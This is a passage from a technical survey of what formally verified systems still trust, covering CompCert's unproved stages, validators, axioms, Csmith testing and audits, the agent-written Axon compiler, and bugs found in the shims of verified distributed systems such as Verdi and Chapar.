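The pre-parser exists because C's grammar is ambiguous. The line `t * x;` declares `x` as a pointer if `t` is the name of a type, and multiplies two numbers if `t` is a variable. The pre-parser keeps track of which names are types, and the proved parser relies on that classification.

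Elaboration makes substantive changes to the program. C lets a function have a private variable that keeps its value between calls, but CompCert's internal version of C has no such variables, so elaboration makes them global and renames them where names would clash. The theorem takes the finished tree as its source program S, so if elaboration builds the wrong tree, the proved passes correctly translate the wrong program. A user can reduce this risk by having the compiler print the simplified program as C text and running the verification tools on that text, as CompCert's website suggests. An elaboration error that matters to the property being proved would then show up in the proof.

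Between the tree and the assembly code, the program passes through eight intermediate languages, each closer to the machine. Each language has a formal definition, and the developers join the proofs of the 15 passes end to end. According to the manual, the proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including all optimisations and all code generation. The remaining 10% includes preprocessing, which the manual says has no mathematical specification, so nobody can state a theorem about it.

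The last proved pass produces a data structure that lists instructions, some of which no processor has. These pseudo-instructions stand for jobs such as creating a stack frame (the memory a function uses while it runs), copying a block of memory or jumping through a table of addresses. Unproved code replaces them with real instructions. CompCert's developers left this expansion outside the proof partly because their memory model cannot express it. The model puts each variable in a separate block, and a pointer consists of a block name and a position inside the block. A real processor creates a stack frame by subtracting a number from a register, but that subtraction has no meaning in the model because the separate blocks do not form one continuous memory.

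An expansion often needs a register for temporary values. The formal definition of the pseudo-instruction lists the registers it may overwrite, but the expansion code is in a different file, and developers have to keep the two consistent by hand. If the expansion overwrites a register missing from the list, the proof still allows an earlier pass to keep a needed value there, and the program loses that value at run time. A developer could therefore add a new optimisation with a valid correctness proof, and the compiler could still produce wrong programs. Monniaux and Boulmé found most of CompCert's known faults in this last part of the compiler and none in the proved passes.

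Printing errors can go undetected, even though printing looks simple and needs only one rule per instruction. The assembler rejects malformed text, but no later stage detects the error if a rule produces a valid but different instruction, for example one with two arguments swapped.

### Untrusted helpers and proved checkers

Not all of the code inside the proved passes has a proof. Some algorithms are hard to prove correct or would be slow if written in the style the proof requires. For these, the developers use ordinary code to find an answer and proved code to check it. Leroy calls the checker a verified validator if someone has proved that

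Validate(S, C) = true implies S ≈ C

where S ≈ C means that C preserves the behaviour of S in the sense of the theorem. He then defines a new compiler that runs the untrusted one, passes its output to the validator and reports an error if the validator rejects it. This combined compiler satisfies the same theorem as one whose every line has a proof. The argument takes one step, because the combined compiler only ever returns code that the validator accepted.

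CompCert's register allocator works this way. Most of the compiler acts as if the processor had unlimited registers. The allocator has to fit their contents into the few real ones, and two values can share a register only if the program never needs both at once. Take these three lines:

1. a = x + 1
2. b = x × 2
3. return a + b

After line 1 the program still needs both a and x, so they must be in different registers. After line 2 it no longer needs x, so b can take over x's register. The values form a graph in which a is linked to x and to b, and the allocator has to give linked values different registers. This is graph colouring, and a good solution is hard to find in general but easy to check.

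In the 2009 version, untrusted code proposed an assignment. The proved checker then confirmed that the two ends of every link had different registers, that whole numbers and floating-point numbers went to the right kind of register, and that no value sat in a register reserved for other purposes. If the allocator had put both a and x in register 3, line 1 would have overwritten x, and line 2 would have computed b from the wrong number. The checker would have stopped the compilation because a and x were linked but shared a register. The proof shows that under any assignment that passes, every value the program still needs is in its assigned place at each point.

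CompCert 2.0, released in 2013, introduced a new register allocator that also relies on checking the result. *DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the present checker as comparing the program before and after allocation, including the instructions that move values to memory when registers run out.

One component proposes and another checks, as in a verifier-gated agent, and compilers have used this arrangement every day for well over a decade. A bad allocator can make compilation fail, but it can't make an accepted program wrong unless the checker's theorem or its assumptions fail. The compiler has an advantage over such an agent because its checker compares two programs with formally defined meanings, so it needs no information about the world outside them.

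Priya and colleagues measured how much the quality of the proposals matters. Their tool, DeCompCert, reconstructs C code from the assembly code that CompCert produced. Untrusted programs propose the C code, and proved validators accept a proposal only if the assembly code matches its behaviour. When the researchers supplied the exact argument and result types of every function, the tool succeeded in all 3,173 test cases. Assembly text does not contain those types, and when the tool had to guess them by itself, it succeeded in 59.2% of 3,164 cases. Suggestions from the commercial decompiler IDA, along with information about the target platform, raised this to 76.1%, and further improvements and longer searches raised it to 82.4%.

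The validators were the same throughout, so better guesses produced more answers without weakening the check. However, the theorem starts from a typed version of the assembly program, which an unproved part of the tool builds from the text. In the harder experiments, this version includes guessed types. The validators guarantee that the C code agrees with the typed program, but they cannot establish that the typed program is a correct reading of the text.

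Framatome's nuclear safety software relies on a checker that has no proof, which gives weaker assurance. Engineers draw diagrams in which lines connect function blocks, and a code generator turns each diagram into C for CompCert. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a second program that compares the C code with the diagram. It checks that every block appears, that every line connects the right ends, and that the code calls each block before the blocks that depend on it. Framatome requires that the two programs share no source code, which makes it less likely that one mistake affects both. A proof of the checker would rule out any error that lets through a translation that is wrong under the formal meanings of diagrams and C.

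### A true proof and a false answer

CompCert's developers wrote the proved part in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant that is both a programming language and a proof checker. A tool called the extractor translates this part into OCaml, a general-purpose language, where it is combined with the untrusted helpers. Rocq has no access to the helpers' code, so before the proved code can call a helper, a developer has to declare as an axiom that a function of the right type exists. Rocq accepts axioms without proof.

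Monniaux and Boulmé show how a careless axiom can make a proved result false in the running program. In their example, a developer declares an outside function f and adds the axiom that f always returns a number of at least 3. Rocq then accepts a proof that the test "is f(x) at least 3?" always returns true. But the developer connects f to an OCaml function that returns 0, so the test returns false when the extracted program runs. This is not a bug in the proof checker, since the conclusion does follow from the axiom.

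CompCert contains no axioms of this kind about what its outside functions return. But just declaring that an outside function f exists carries a subtler risk. A Rocq function always returns the same result for the same argument, so f() = f() is provable. An OCaml implementation of f could increment a counter at each call and return the new total. The first call would then return 1 and the second 2, so the equality proved in Rocq would be false when the program runs.

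CompCert is exposed to this in principle. Its register allocator keeps a few variables between calls, so it might return different assignments for the same function, while the proof treats the allocator as a mathematical function. This would cause harm only if the compiler called the allocator twice on the same input and went wrong because the answers differed. Monniaux and Boulmé think this is unlikely but not obviously impossible. CompCert-KVX, an extended version of the compiler, treats some of its helpers as functions that may return a different answer each time. That removes the problem for those helpers, but proofs about them take more work. Doing it everywhere would mean rewriting much of the compiler.

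Monniaux notes that the axioms CompCert uses for command-line options add nothing to the trusted base. Each option has one axiom, which declares that a true-or-false setting exists. The proofs have to work for either value, and the setting stays fixed once the compiler has read it.

The rest of the toolchain also has to be correct. Rocq's kernel, which checks proofs, has had on average one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé are not very worried about this, because a CompCert developer would have to trigger such a bug by accident while proving a faulty optimisation correct, and the fault would have to be rare enough to escape testing. The extractor has fewer users to find its bugs, and CompCert may be its only major user. OCaml's type checker would normally catch some extraction errors, but the extractor sometimes inserts a command that switches this check off, because Rocq allows types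 that OCaml cannot express. The OCaml compiler, which translates the extracted code, has no correctness proof.

Monniaux and Boulmé know of no case in which a fault in the extractor, or an axiom that connects Rocq to outside code, made CompCert produce a wrong program. They conclude that researchers pay the extractor and these axioms more attention than the record justifies, and that checking the assembly definitions against real processors would improve reliability more.

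### Assumptions about the surroundings

A compiled program usually runs alongside code from other compilers. An application binary interface (ABI) is the set of conventions that lets code from different compilers work together, such as which registers carry a function's arguments. CompCert's developers try to follow each platform's ABI, but they have never stated the conventions formally in one place. Some are in the calling rules, and others are implicit in the choice of instructions.

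The CompCert website limits the formal guarantee to whole programs compiled with CompCert, although in practice people link its output with libraries compiled by GCC. This linking can cause errors when a 64-bit register holds a 32-bit number. Depending on the platform, the unused half of the register may have to contain zeros or copies of the sign bit, or it may be allowed to contain anything. CompCert's model represents only the 32-bit value, with no unused half. If a function compiled with another compiler leaves arbitrary bits there while CompCert's code relies on zeros, the program can compute a wrong result without contradicting the theorem.

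CompCert's model assumes that memory never runs out. A C program requests memory by calling malloc, which returns a null pointer if none is left, and careful programmers test for that. In the model, malloc always succeeds, so an optimisation that deletes the test could be proved correct. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no CompCert optimisation that does so. A research version called CompCertS drops the assumption of infinite memory, but this required a large extension to the compiler.

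For floating-point arithmetic, the definitions assume that the processor rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent. A library function can switch the processor to another rounding mode, and the program's arithmetic then no longer matches the definition that the proof uses. The model also has no concurrency, so the theorem does not cover programs whose threads share memory.

These boundaries lead to odd differences in what has to be proved. CompCert's developers trust a processor's division instruction or, if it has none, the library routine that the program calls instead. But if they want the compiler to replace the division with simpler instructions, they have to prove the replacement correct. Monniaux and Boulmé defend this by arguing that many people have tested the hardware and the library, whereas few would have tested the replacement.

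### Moving the boundary

CompCert's theorem originally covered only programs compiled as a single file, but large C projects consist of many files that a linker joins. Version 2.7, released in 2016, extended the proof to separately compiled files. The extended proof covers a model of linking, and the actual linker is still an outside program.

CompCertELF, a research extension for x86 processors, extends the proof to object files in ELF, the standard format on Linux, by adding a proved assembler. Monniaux and Boulmé report that it also has a proved linker for part of ELF on 32-bit x86. CompCertELF is not part of the official compiler.

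AbsInt's commercial tool Valex checks each executable for errors introduced by the assembler or linker. It compares the executable with CompCert's saved copy of its internal assembly program. This is translation validation, like the binary check for seL4. According to the manual, Valex provides additional assurance, but there are still no formal guarantees for assembling and linking. Because the comparison starts from the internal assembly program, it can't detect earlier errors, such as those made during elaboration.

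CakeML, a verified compiler for a large part of Standard ML, generates machine code directly, so its users don't have to trust a separate assembler. Its developers argue that producing binary code from definitions in a proof assistant is also safer than extracting them to a language such as OCaml. Monniaux and Boulmé doubt this. Extraction adds a lot of trusted code, but a direct generator still depends on a correct model of the instructions and of the interface to other software. Mistakes in that model usually come to light through heavy use, and OCaml's code generator gets far more use than one built for a few verified projects. A proof can't settle whether a small trusted base with few users is safer than a large one with many.

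CompCert's current version is 3.17, from February 2026. According to its release history, the last stage or language feature to move from trusted to proved code was the bit field, a variable that occupies only part of a machine word, in version 3.10 of November 2021. Since then, the proved middle of the compiler has grown. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.16*, for example, lists optimisations that now remove more useless 64-bit calculations and repeated calls to certain built-in functions.

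Some of CompCert's new features are in code that is trusted without proof. CompCert's *Release 3.12, 2022-11-25* (2022) added support for irregular forms of C's switch statement through an unproved rewrite of the source, which users have to turn on. Several of the fixes in AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17* concern elaboration and other steps that run before the proved passes.

Berard and Kreckel reduced the trusted base in Chamois-CompCert, a research version of the compiler. In the official compiler, unproved code decides how to copy a block of memory, depending on its size and position. Chamois-CompCert makes these decisions in a proved pass, which splits the block into pieces that the processor can copy with single loads and stores. The trusted code only translates each kind of piece by a fixed rule. Berard and Kreckel could not remove this code entirely, because a copied byte may be a fragment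 of a pointer, which CompCert's model cannot treat as an ordinary byte.

Framatome wanted the change for speed, since the C code generated from its diagrams consists largely of such copies. On 82 processor configurations, the functions that copy input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Sorting the variables to suit the new pass raised the average speedup to 1.90. Berard and Kreckel say some practical and administrative work remains before Framatome can add the new compiler to its toolchain.

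## Bugs found in CompCert by random testing and by audit

Under CompCert's theorem, a silent wrong-code bug can come only from the stages without a proof or from the definitions of C and assembly that the proof takes as given. Two groups have searched these in detail. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, ran randomly generated programs through CompCert and ten other compilers. In 2022, Monniaux and Boulmé examined CompCert's trusted code and the record of its repairs.

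### How Csmith tests a compiler

To catch a compiler producing wrong code, a tester has to know what the program should have printed, and for a random program nobody knows. Differential testing gets around this by running the same input through several implementations and treating disagreement as evidence of a bug. Csmith, the generator that Yang and colleagues wrote, is built for it:

1. Csmith writes a random C program that ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its global variables (pointers excepted).
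2. A script compiles the program with several compilers and runs each result.
3. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the majority shows which one to suspect.

This works only if the C standard gives the program exactly one meaning. The 1999 standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several results. For example, if x is the largest signed integer, x + 1 overflows, which is undefined. GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all evaluated (x + 1) > x as true, but also evaluated the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer. The standard allows both results, so a program that overflows can print different checksums under two correct compilers.

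Csmith is about 40,000 lines long, and most of its complexity comes from avoiding such cases. It builds a program piece by piece from a grammar, choosing each piece at random and keeping it only if it passes a set of safety checks. Arithmetic that might overflow goes through wrapper functions that test for overflow first. In `p + f()`, if `f` might change `p`, the sum could depend on which side the compiler evaluates first, so Csmith discards the call and generates something else.

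Loops are harder, because a later statement can make an earlier one unsafe. A loop might store 3 through a pointer p and then set p to null at the end of its body. The store is safe on the first pass but undefined on the second. Csmith therefore repeats its pointer analysis when it closes a loop, and deletes statements from the end until the whole program is safe again.

Differential testing would miss an error that every compiler under test makes in the same way. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong checksum. They suspect this is because most bugs are in code that works on a compiler's internal form of the program, which differs greatly between compilers.

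### The results of 2011

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently miscompiled another. The commercial ones did both within a few hours of testing. Most of the effort went into GCC and LLVM, whose developers fixed the bugs and so made room for rarer ones to show. This is where those bugs were:

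| Part of the compiler | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Front end (reads the source and assigns types) | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end (optimises) | 49 | 75 |
| Back end (produces machine code) | 17 | 74 |
| Not classified | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 79 | 202 |
| Wrong-code bugs in the total | 29 | 66 |

The share of bugs in the middle end is large partly because Yang and colleagues tuned Csmith to exercise optimisers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release.

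The most common cause was a faulty safety check, the test a compiler makes before it applies an optimisation. LLVM, for example, could shorten "x equals c1, or x is less than c2" to "x is less than c2", which is correct whenever c1 is less than c2. One version applied this rule to "x equals 0, or x is less than −3", although the original is true when x is 0 and the shortened form is false. The check passed because LLVM compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into a number above four billion. In CompCert's proved passes, a developer who made this mistake would have been unable to complete the proof.

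### Two faults in CompCert

The first silent wrong-code bug that Csmith exposed in CompCert also confused signed and unsigned numbers:

```c
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

In C, `1 && x` is 0 if x is zero and 1 otherwise. The result is a signed integer even though x is unsigned, so the comparison is signed too. Since −1 is less than both 0 and 1, the function should always return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors produced code that returned 0. An unsigned comparison would give the same result, because the 32 bits of −1 would then stand for 4,294,967,295, which is greater than 0 or 1.

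This bug and five others like it were in the unverified front end. The proved passes faithfully translated a program that already contained the wrong comparison. Partly because of these reports, Leroy extended the proved part of CompCert to cover C's implicit conversions, including integer promotions, which convert small integer types before arithmetic. Fixing the six faults individually would have been quicker, but a proof also rules out faults that Csmith had not yet found.

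The second problem was in the formal definition of PowerPC assembly. It appeared in two bugs where CompCert generated instructions such as this one:

`stwu r1, -44432(r1)`

Register r1 holds the stack pointer. The instruction stores r1's old value 44,432 bytes lower in memory and sets r1 to that address, which makes room for a function's local variables. But the offset has to fit in a signed 16-bit field, which holds only −32,768 to 32,767.

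The assembler rejected the instruction, and the compilation failed. CompCert's definition set no limit on the offset because its developers expected the assembler to catch such values. If the assembler had instead silently kept the lowest 16 bits, the offset would have become −44,432 + 65,536 = 21,104. The stack pointer would have moved up by 21,104 bytes instead of down by 44,432, into memory that the calling functions were using, and the new function's variables would have overwritten theirs. The proof would still have been valid, because the definition allowed any offset.

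The assembler that prevented the harm was unverified, and the mistake recurred. Monniaux and Boulmé report similar faults in CompCert for 64-bit Arm and in CakeML, the verified ML compiler, for MIPS-64. They warn that the assembler might one day accept a value of the wrong size.

### Six CPU-years without a wrong-code error

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six CPU-years. As of early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code error. It lacked the middle-end bugs they had found in all the other compilers. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of how people build verified software, reports that Csmith found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert. That is accurate as long as the PowerPC definition counts as an assumption rather than a verified part.

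A clean run is stronger evidence if the test was likely to find any bug that existed. Csmith had found wrong-code errors in every other compiler it tested, so its clean run here is real evidence. Because Csmith tests the finished compiler, that evidence also applies to more than the proved algorithms. An error by the extractor, which turns the proved code into OCaml, could have shown up in the checksums as easily as a faulty optimisation.

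Simple arithmetic shows how far such evidence goes. If a compiler goes wrong on a fraction p of the programs that a generator produces, it gets n independent programs right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a compiler failed on three in a million programs, a test of a million randomly generated programs would still have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. A million programs without an error are therefore good evidence that the compiler fails on fewer than about three in a million programs of that kind.

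One of Csmith's developers later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0, and another million through version 2.1 with heavy use of a new optimisation, function inlining. Neither run found any wrong-code errors. GCC and LLVM's C compiler did almost as well with their optimisers switched off, and their only error was one by GCC in the first million programs. CompCert stands out because it passed while producing faster code than those two do without optimisation.

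Csmith's results apply only to the kinds of programs it generates. In 2011, it did not generate floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation. Its programs could not trigger a bug that needs one of these, so six CPU-years of clean results are no evidence that such bugs are absent, and running Csmith for longer would not change that. This hardly matters for the proved passes, since the theorem covers every feature in CompCert's definition of C. But testing was the main evidence for the unproved stages, so their handling of features that Csmith never generated was neither proved nor tested.

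### What the audit found

Monniaux and Boulmé examined the official compiler and two extended versions. One of these, CompCert-KVX, adds optimisations and support for a processor made by the company Kalray. These are the main faults they describe:

| Fault | Version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A local variable's size taken from a global variable of the same name | official | wrong program, no warning |
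| Fused multiply-add printed with its arguments in the wrong order | official | wrong program, no warning |
| Badly aligned offsets when copying memory on 64-bit Arm | official | assembler refuses the code |
| Wrong test for shared registers when copying memory, on four architectures | official | wrong program, no warning |
| Overwritten registers missing from the definitions, on three architectures | official | none at the time |
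| "nand" instruction printed as "and" | KVX | wrong program, no warning |
| Speculative load defined as returning 0 | KVX | none reported |

A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c in one instruction. With a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, the answer is 10, but swapping a and c gives 14. The fault remained for a long time because CompCert used the affected instructions only when a programmer asked for one by name. The 2011 version of Csmith could not have found it, because it generated neither floating-point numbers nor such requests. The KVX developers found the "nand" fault by random testing. A nand inverts every bit of the result of an "and", so for 6 and 3 the right result is −3, but the misprinted instruction gives 2.

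The memory-copying fault was the most widespread, affecting 32-bit and 64-bit Arm, PowerPC and RISC-V. Code that copies a block needs registers for the two addresses and others for the data. If the compiler picks a data register that still holds an address, the first load overwrites that address. The free registers vary from case to case, and the unproved code that distinguished the cases contained a wrong test. The program still compiled, assembled and linked without errors or warnings.

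An assembly definition can follow the processor manual and still be wrong, as happened with the speculative load. This instruction reads a value from memory before the program has checked whether it needs it. If the address is invalid, the instruction returns 0 instead of stopping the program. *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a speculative load shortens a loop from 8 cycles to 6.

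CompCert-KVX's definition said that a speculative load from an invalid address returns 0. CompCert treats any address just past the end of an array as invalid, but the processor checks only whether the address lies in a page of memory that the program may use. The bytes after an array usually lie in such a page, in which case the real instruction returns whatever is stored there. A developer could have proved an optimisation correct by relying on the 0, and the compiled program might then have read something else. The KVX developers changed the result to CompCert's "undefined" value, which stands for any value, so no proof can rely on it being 0.

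### The incomplete register lists

On 32-bit Arm, 64-bit Arm and RISC-V, some of CompCert's lists of the registers that a pseudo-instruction may overwrite were incomplete. As far as Monniaux and Boulmé could tell, this never caused CompCert to compile a program incorrectly, because it did not keep any lasting values in the omitted registers.

One common optimisation would have changed that. When one function calls another, these processors put the return address in a register. A function that makes further calls has to save this address on the stack, because the next call overwrites the register. A leaf function, which calls nothing, can leave the address where it is and save two memory accesses. CompCert does this only on PowerPC, and only in part. Suppose a developer had added it for 64-bit Arm or RISC-V:

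1. The program calls a leaf function. The return address is in its register, and the function does not save it.
2. The function executes a pseudo-instruction whose expansion uses that register for a temporary value.
3. The function ends and jumps to the address in the register, which is now the leftover temporary value.

Under the definition, step 2 left the register unchanged, so the developer who added the optimisation would have made no mistake, and its proof would have succeeded along with every other proof in the compiler.

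Testing whole programs, as Csmith does, could not have revealed these faults beforehand, however long the testing ran, because no program yet made the compiler go wrong. A null result applies only to the version tested, and a later change to one part, even a proved one, can make a false assumption in another part matter for the first time. Finding the error in advance required comparing each list with the code that expands the pseudo-instruction, or running the expansion by itself and checking every register.

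Monniaux and Boulmé propose removing the need for such comparisons by splitting each complicated pseudo-instruction into several simple ones, each with one fixed expansion and a fixed list of registers. Proved code would choose between them. This would also make each expansion easier to test by itself.

### Where the remaining effort should go

Neither the audit nor Csmith found a bug in the verified parts. Monniaux and Boulmé trace most of the faults to ordinary causes: printing rules are tedious to write, the expansions have many cases that nobody tested individually, and two files must agree, but no tool compares them. Systematic testing of every case would deal with much of this. They therefore consider checking the assembly definitions against real machines a higher priority than removing axioms and the extractor from the trusted base, although experts in proof assistants find the removal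 work more interesting.

The record supports them, because the same tests could have exposed faults in the extractor and found none. But their recommendation is harder to follow than it sounds. A formal model of the 64-bit Arm instruction set, written in a language called Sail, has already been tested against Arm's own validation suite. CompCert can't simply adopt it, because CompCert models the processor more abstractly, and the Sail model would not cover the conventions for working with other compilers' code.

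They also say that CompCert's releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. The gap in wrong-code bugs looks smaller in Csmith's 2011 counts, which were six in CompCert's front end, 29 in all of GCC and 66 in LLVM. CompCert is also much smaller and has fewer users to report faults. The difference in where the bugs occur is better established than the ratio. Nobody found wrong-code bugs in CompCert's optimiser, while the other compilers had them in theirs.

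### Later methods and newer compilers

Csmith needs a second compiler, or at least a second set of options, to compare with. Equivalence modulo inputs, which *Compiler Testing* (2018) dates to 2014, instead compares a program with a variant of itself. The tester runs the program on one input and notes which statements never execute. Deleting those statements changes the code the optimiser works on but can't change what the program should do on that input, so a different output means a compiler bug. The first tool of this kind, Orion, found many bugs in GCC and LLVM.

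The KVX developers routinely compile programs from the random generators Csmith and YARPGen with both GCC and CompCert-KVX, run the results on a simulated processor and compare the checksums. Monniaux, Gourdin and colleagues (2023), in *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler*, describe how they combine tests with proofs while extending CompCert, and conclude that formally verified software may still need extensive testing. CompCert's definition of C needs testing too, and Campbell, in *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*, built an executable equivalent of it so that people can run test suites against the definition.

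New test generators continue to find bugs in unverified compilers. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM from 72 hours of testing, 79 of them in the front end. Most are crashes and failed internal checks, and only 48 came from programs that compile, so the figures are not comparable with Csmith's wrong-code results. *RVISmith* (2025) found five wrong-result bugs by focusing on functions that give C programmers direct access to RISC-V's vector instructions. CompCert's fused multiply-add bug was in the same kind of function. Few programs use these functions, and general-purpose generators tend to omit them. For Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) counts 25 miscompilation bugs. Its random tester caught 17 of them before they reached production.

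Axon, a recent verified compiler that can be compared more directly with CompCert, translates a small programming language into 64-bit Arm assembly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the compiler and its proofs in the proof assistant Lean under Martin Rinard's supervision. As in CompCert, the printer and the definition of the assembly language are trusted. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, tested those two parts much as Monniaux and Boulmé had recommended. A script generated random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions, computed the result of each from the formal definition, ran it on a real processor and compared the final states.

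Of the first 8,200 sequences, 6,760 revealed a defect. The agent traced these failures to four causes and found a fifth during the repairs. Three of the causes were in the printer, one was in the definition and one involved both. After the repairs, 4,600 new sequences ran without a mismatch. The agent also wrote the test scripts, which is a weakness, though a physical chip ultimately determined whether a test passed.

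One of the five repeated the old PowerPC mistake. When a program compared a register with a large negative constant, the constant overflowed its field in the instruction, and the assembler rejected it. Another was in the definition of floating-point comparison, which treated the bits of the two numbers as signed integers. This works for positive numbers but reverses the order of negative ones, so −1.0 counts as less than −2.0. The proofs had passed with this definition, and the agent had to revise 24 lines of them when the definition changed.

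This method tests instructions one sequence at a time, so it can try registers that the compiler would not currently choose. Such tests could have exposed CompCert's incomplete register lists.

Rinard also tested Axon's optimiser on whole programs, first using a Csmith-style generator and then variants based on equivalence modulo inputs. The optimisations are not themselves proved correct. Each one produces a certificate, and a proved checker discards the optimisation if the certificate fails. The Csmith-style programs led to 27 distinct kinds of rejection. A rejection loses the optimisation's speed gain but cannot make the program wrong. After the repairs, 3,758 programs from the equivalence method produced no new kinds of rejection.

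Rinard (2026) reports in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* that, during Axon's development, a test program gave different results from its reference version because the compiler was storing values in register x18. The processor treats x18 like any other register, but Apple's macOS reserves it, so comparing single instructions would not have revealed the bug. The formal model describes only the hardware, so it had no obvious place for this rule, and Rinard notes that a correctness proof could easily have missed the problem. A separate check now stops the compiler from using x18 and two registers reserved for the linker.

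## Verified distributed systems and a verified file system

A distributed system consists of several servers that exchange messages. It has to give correct answers even when a message arrives twice or not at all, or when a server loses power while writing to its disk. A theorem about such a system therefore depends heavily on how the network and the disk behave. The verified code usually reaches both through a shim, a layer of unverified code that sends and receives messages and saves data.

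In 2015 and 2016, three research groups published servers with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet, from Microsoft Research, and Verdi, from the University of Washington, keep copies of the same service on several machines so that it survives if some of them fail. The machines have to agree on the order of clients' requests, and IronFleet uses the MultiPaxos protocol for this, while Verdi uses Raft. Both groups set out to prove linearizability, which means that clients get only answers that a single server handling one request at a time could have given. Chapar, from MIT, stores values under names, called keys, on several machines. It has a weaker property, causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees the effect of an update can also see the update that led to it.

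| System | What the proof covers | What it assumes of the network | Main trusted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | linearizability and eventual replies, down to the bytes of each packet | may lose, delay or duplicate packets but not alter them | the verifier Dafny and its solver Z3, .NET, Windows |
| Verdi | linearizability | depends on the fault model the developer picks | an OCaml shim for network and disk, Coq, OCaml |
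| Chapar | causal consistency | delivers every message once | an OCaml shim for the network, Coq, OCaml |

Only IronFleet proves that a client that keeps sending its request eventually gets a reply, assuming that enough servers are working and that the network eventually delivers messages on time. The other two theorems would hold even for a server that never replies.

### Where the 16 bugs were

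Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in these three systems for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They read the code, specifications and documentation, noted assumptions that might be false, and wrote tests to check them. They also built a fuzzer, a testing program that made the network and the disk misbehave in ways the operating system permits. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs already known from unverified systems.

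They found 16 bugs:

| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

None of the 16 bugs was in the proved protocol logic, although Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra) and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system.

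The strength of that contrast depends on which bugs are counted. Only 12 of the 555 bugs in the sample, about 2%, were in a protocol, but most of the others were in storage engines, management tools and other parts that the research prototypes hardly have. Protocol bugs made up about one in five of the 58 bugs in communication, recovery, logging and the protocol itself. If the verified servers had the same mix, the chance of finding no protocol bugs alongside their 11 shim bugs would be only about 8%. This is suggestive at best, and Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing bug counts between unused prototypes and large, widely used products.

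They do give a good reason to expect the difference. A mistake in verified code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides it, while a mistake in an unverified shim can survive without a second one.

The finding that bugs cluster at the interface is less certain. Fonseca and colleagues excluded faults in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifiers, and acknowledge that their results may under-represent bugs in other trusted parts. The study therefore shows that a few hundred lines of shim code can hold many bugs, but not that the rest of the trusted base holds fewer.

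### A message that arrives twice

Chapar's servers send each other updates. Before a server applies one, it checks that it has already applied every update that this one depends on. Fonseca and colleagues broke causal consistency with the following sequence, in which A, B and C are clients of different servers:

1. A stores "NA" under `key`.
2. A stores "Request" under `key`.
3. B reads `key` and gets "Request".
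4. B stores "Reply" under `key-effect`.
5. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to C's server.
6. C reads `key-effect` and gets "Reply".
7. C reads `key` and gets "NA".

The duplicate passed the server's check because everything that A's first update depended on had already been applied. The server applied that update again and overwrote "Request" with "NA", so C sees the reply but not the request it answers.

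The algorithm that Chapar's developers proved correct assumes a reliable network, but the shim sends updates by UDP, a basic internet protocol that may drop, duplicate or reorder packets. Lost packets caused a separate bug in which the receiving server held back all later updates that depended on a missing one, and its clients kept reading old values.

The formal model stated this assumption. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that causal consistency holds whenever the model's communication properties hold. They suggested repairs, including replacing UDP, adding acknowledgements and limiting the size of inputs. Whoever wrote the shim could have compared it with the model, but the proof process did not require this.

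Chapar's third shim bug came from an assumption about OCaml's standard library that would have been much harder to spot. The shim used a library function to turn each message into bytes and send it. If the message was too big for a UDP packet, sending failed, but the library kept the beginning of the message in an internal buffer and put it in front of whatever the server sent next. With suitable inputs, the combined bytes formed a valid packet containing an update that no client had requested, and other servers stored it. The library's documentation did not mention this behaviour. OCaml's developers confirmed the problem and began discussing fixes.

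Verdi's shim had simpler faults of the same sort. It separated commands with line breaks but did not check clients' text for them, so a client could insert a second command inside the first. It also relied on each client request arriving whole in a single network read, and the server crashed when only part of one arrived.

### Saved state and a crash at the wrong moment

Verdi was the only one of the three that saved its state to disk and recovered it after a crash. Its shim logged every event and, after every 1,000, replaced the log with a snapshot of the whole state. The safe order is to write the new snapshot, delete the old one, and then empty the log, but the shim erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk.

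Suppose a server has handled 2,000 events, with the first 1,000 saved in a snapshot and the rest in a log. The server erases the old snapshot and loses power before it finishes writing the replacement. The first 1,000 events are now gone from its disk, because the log starts at event 1,001.

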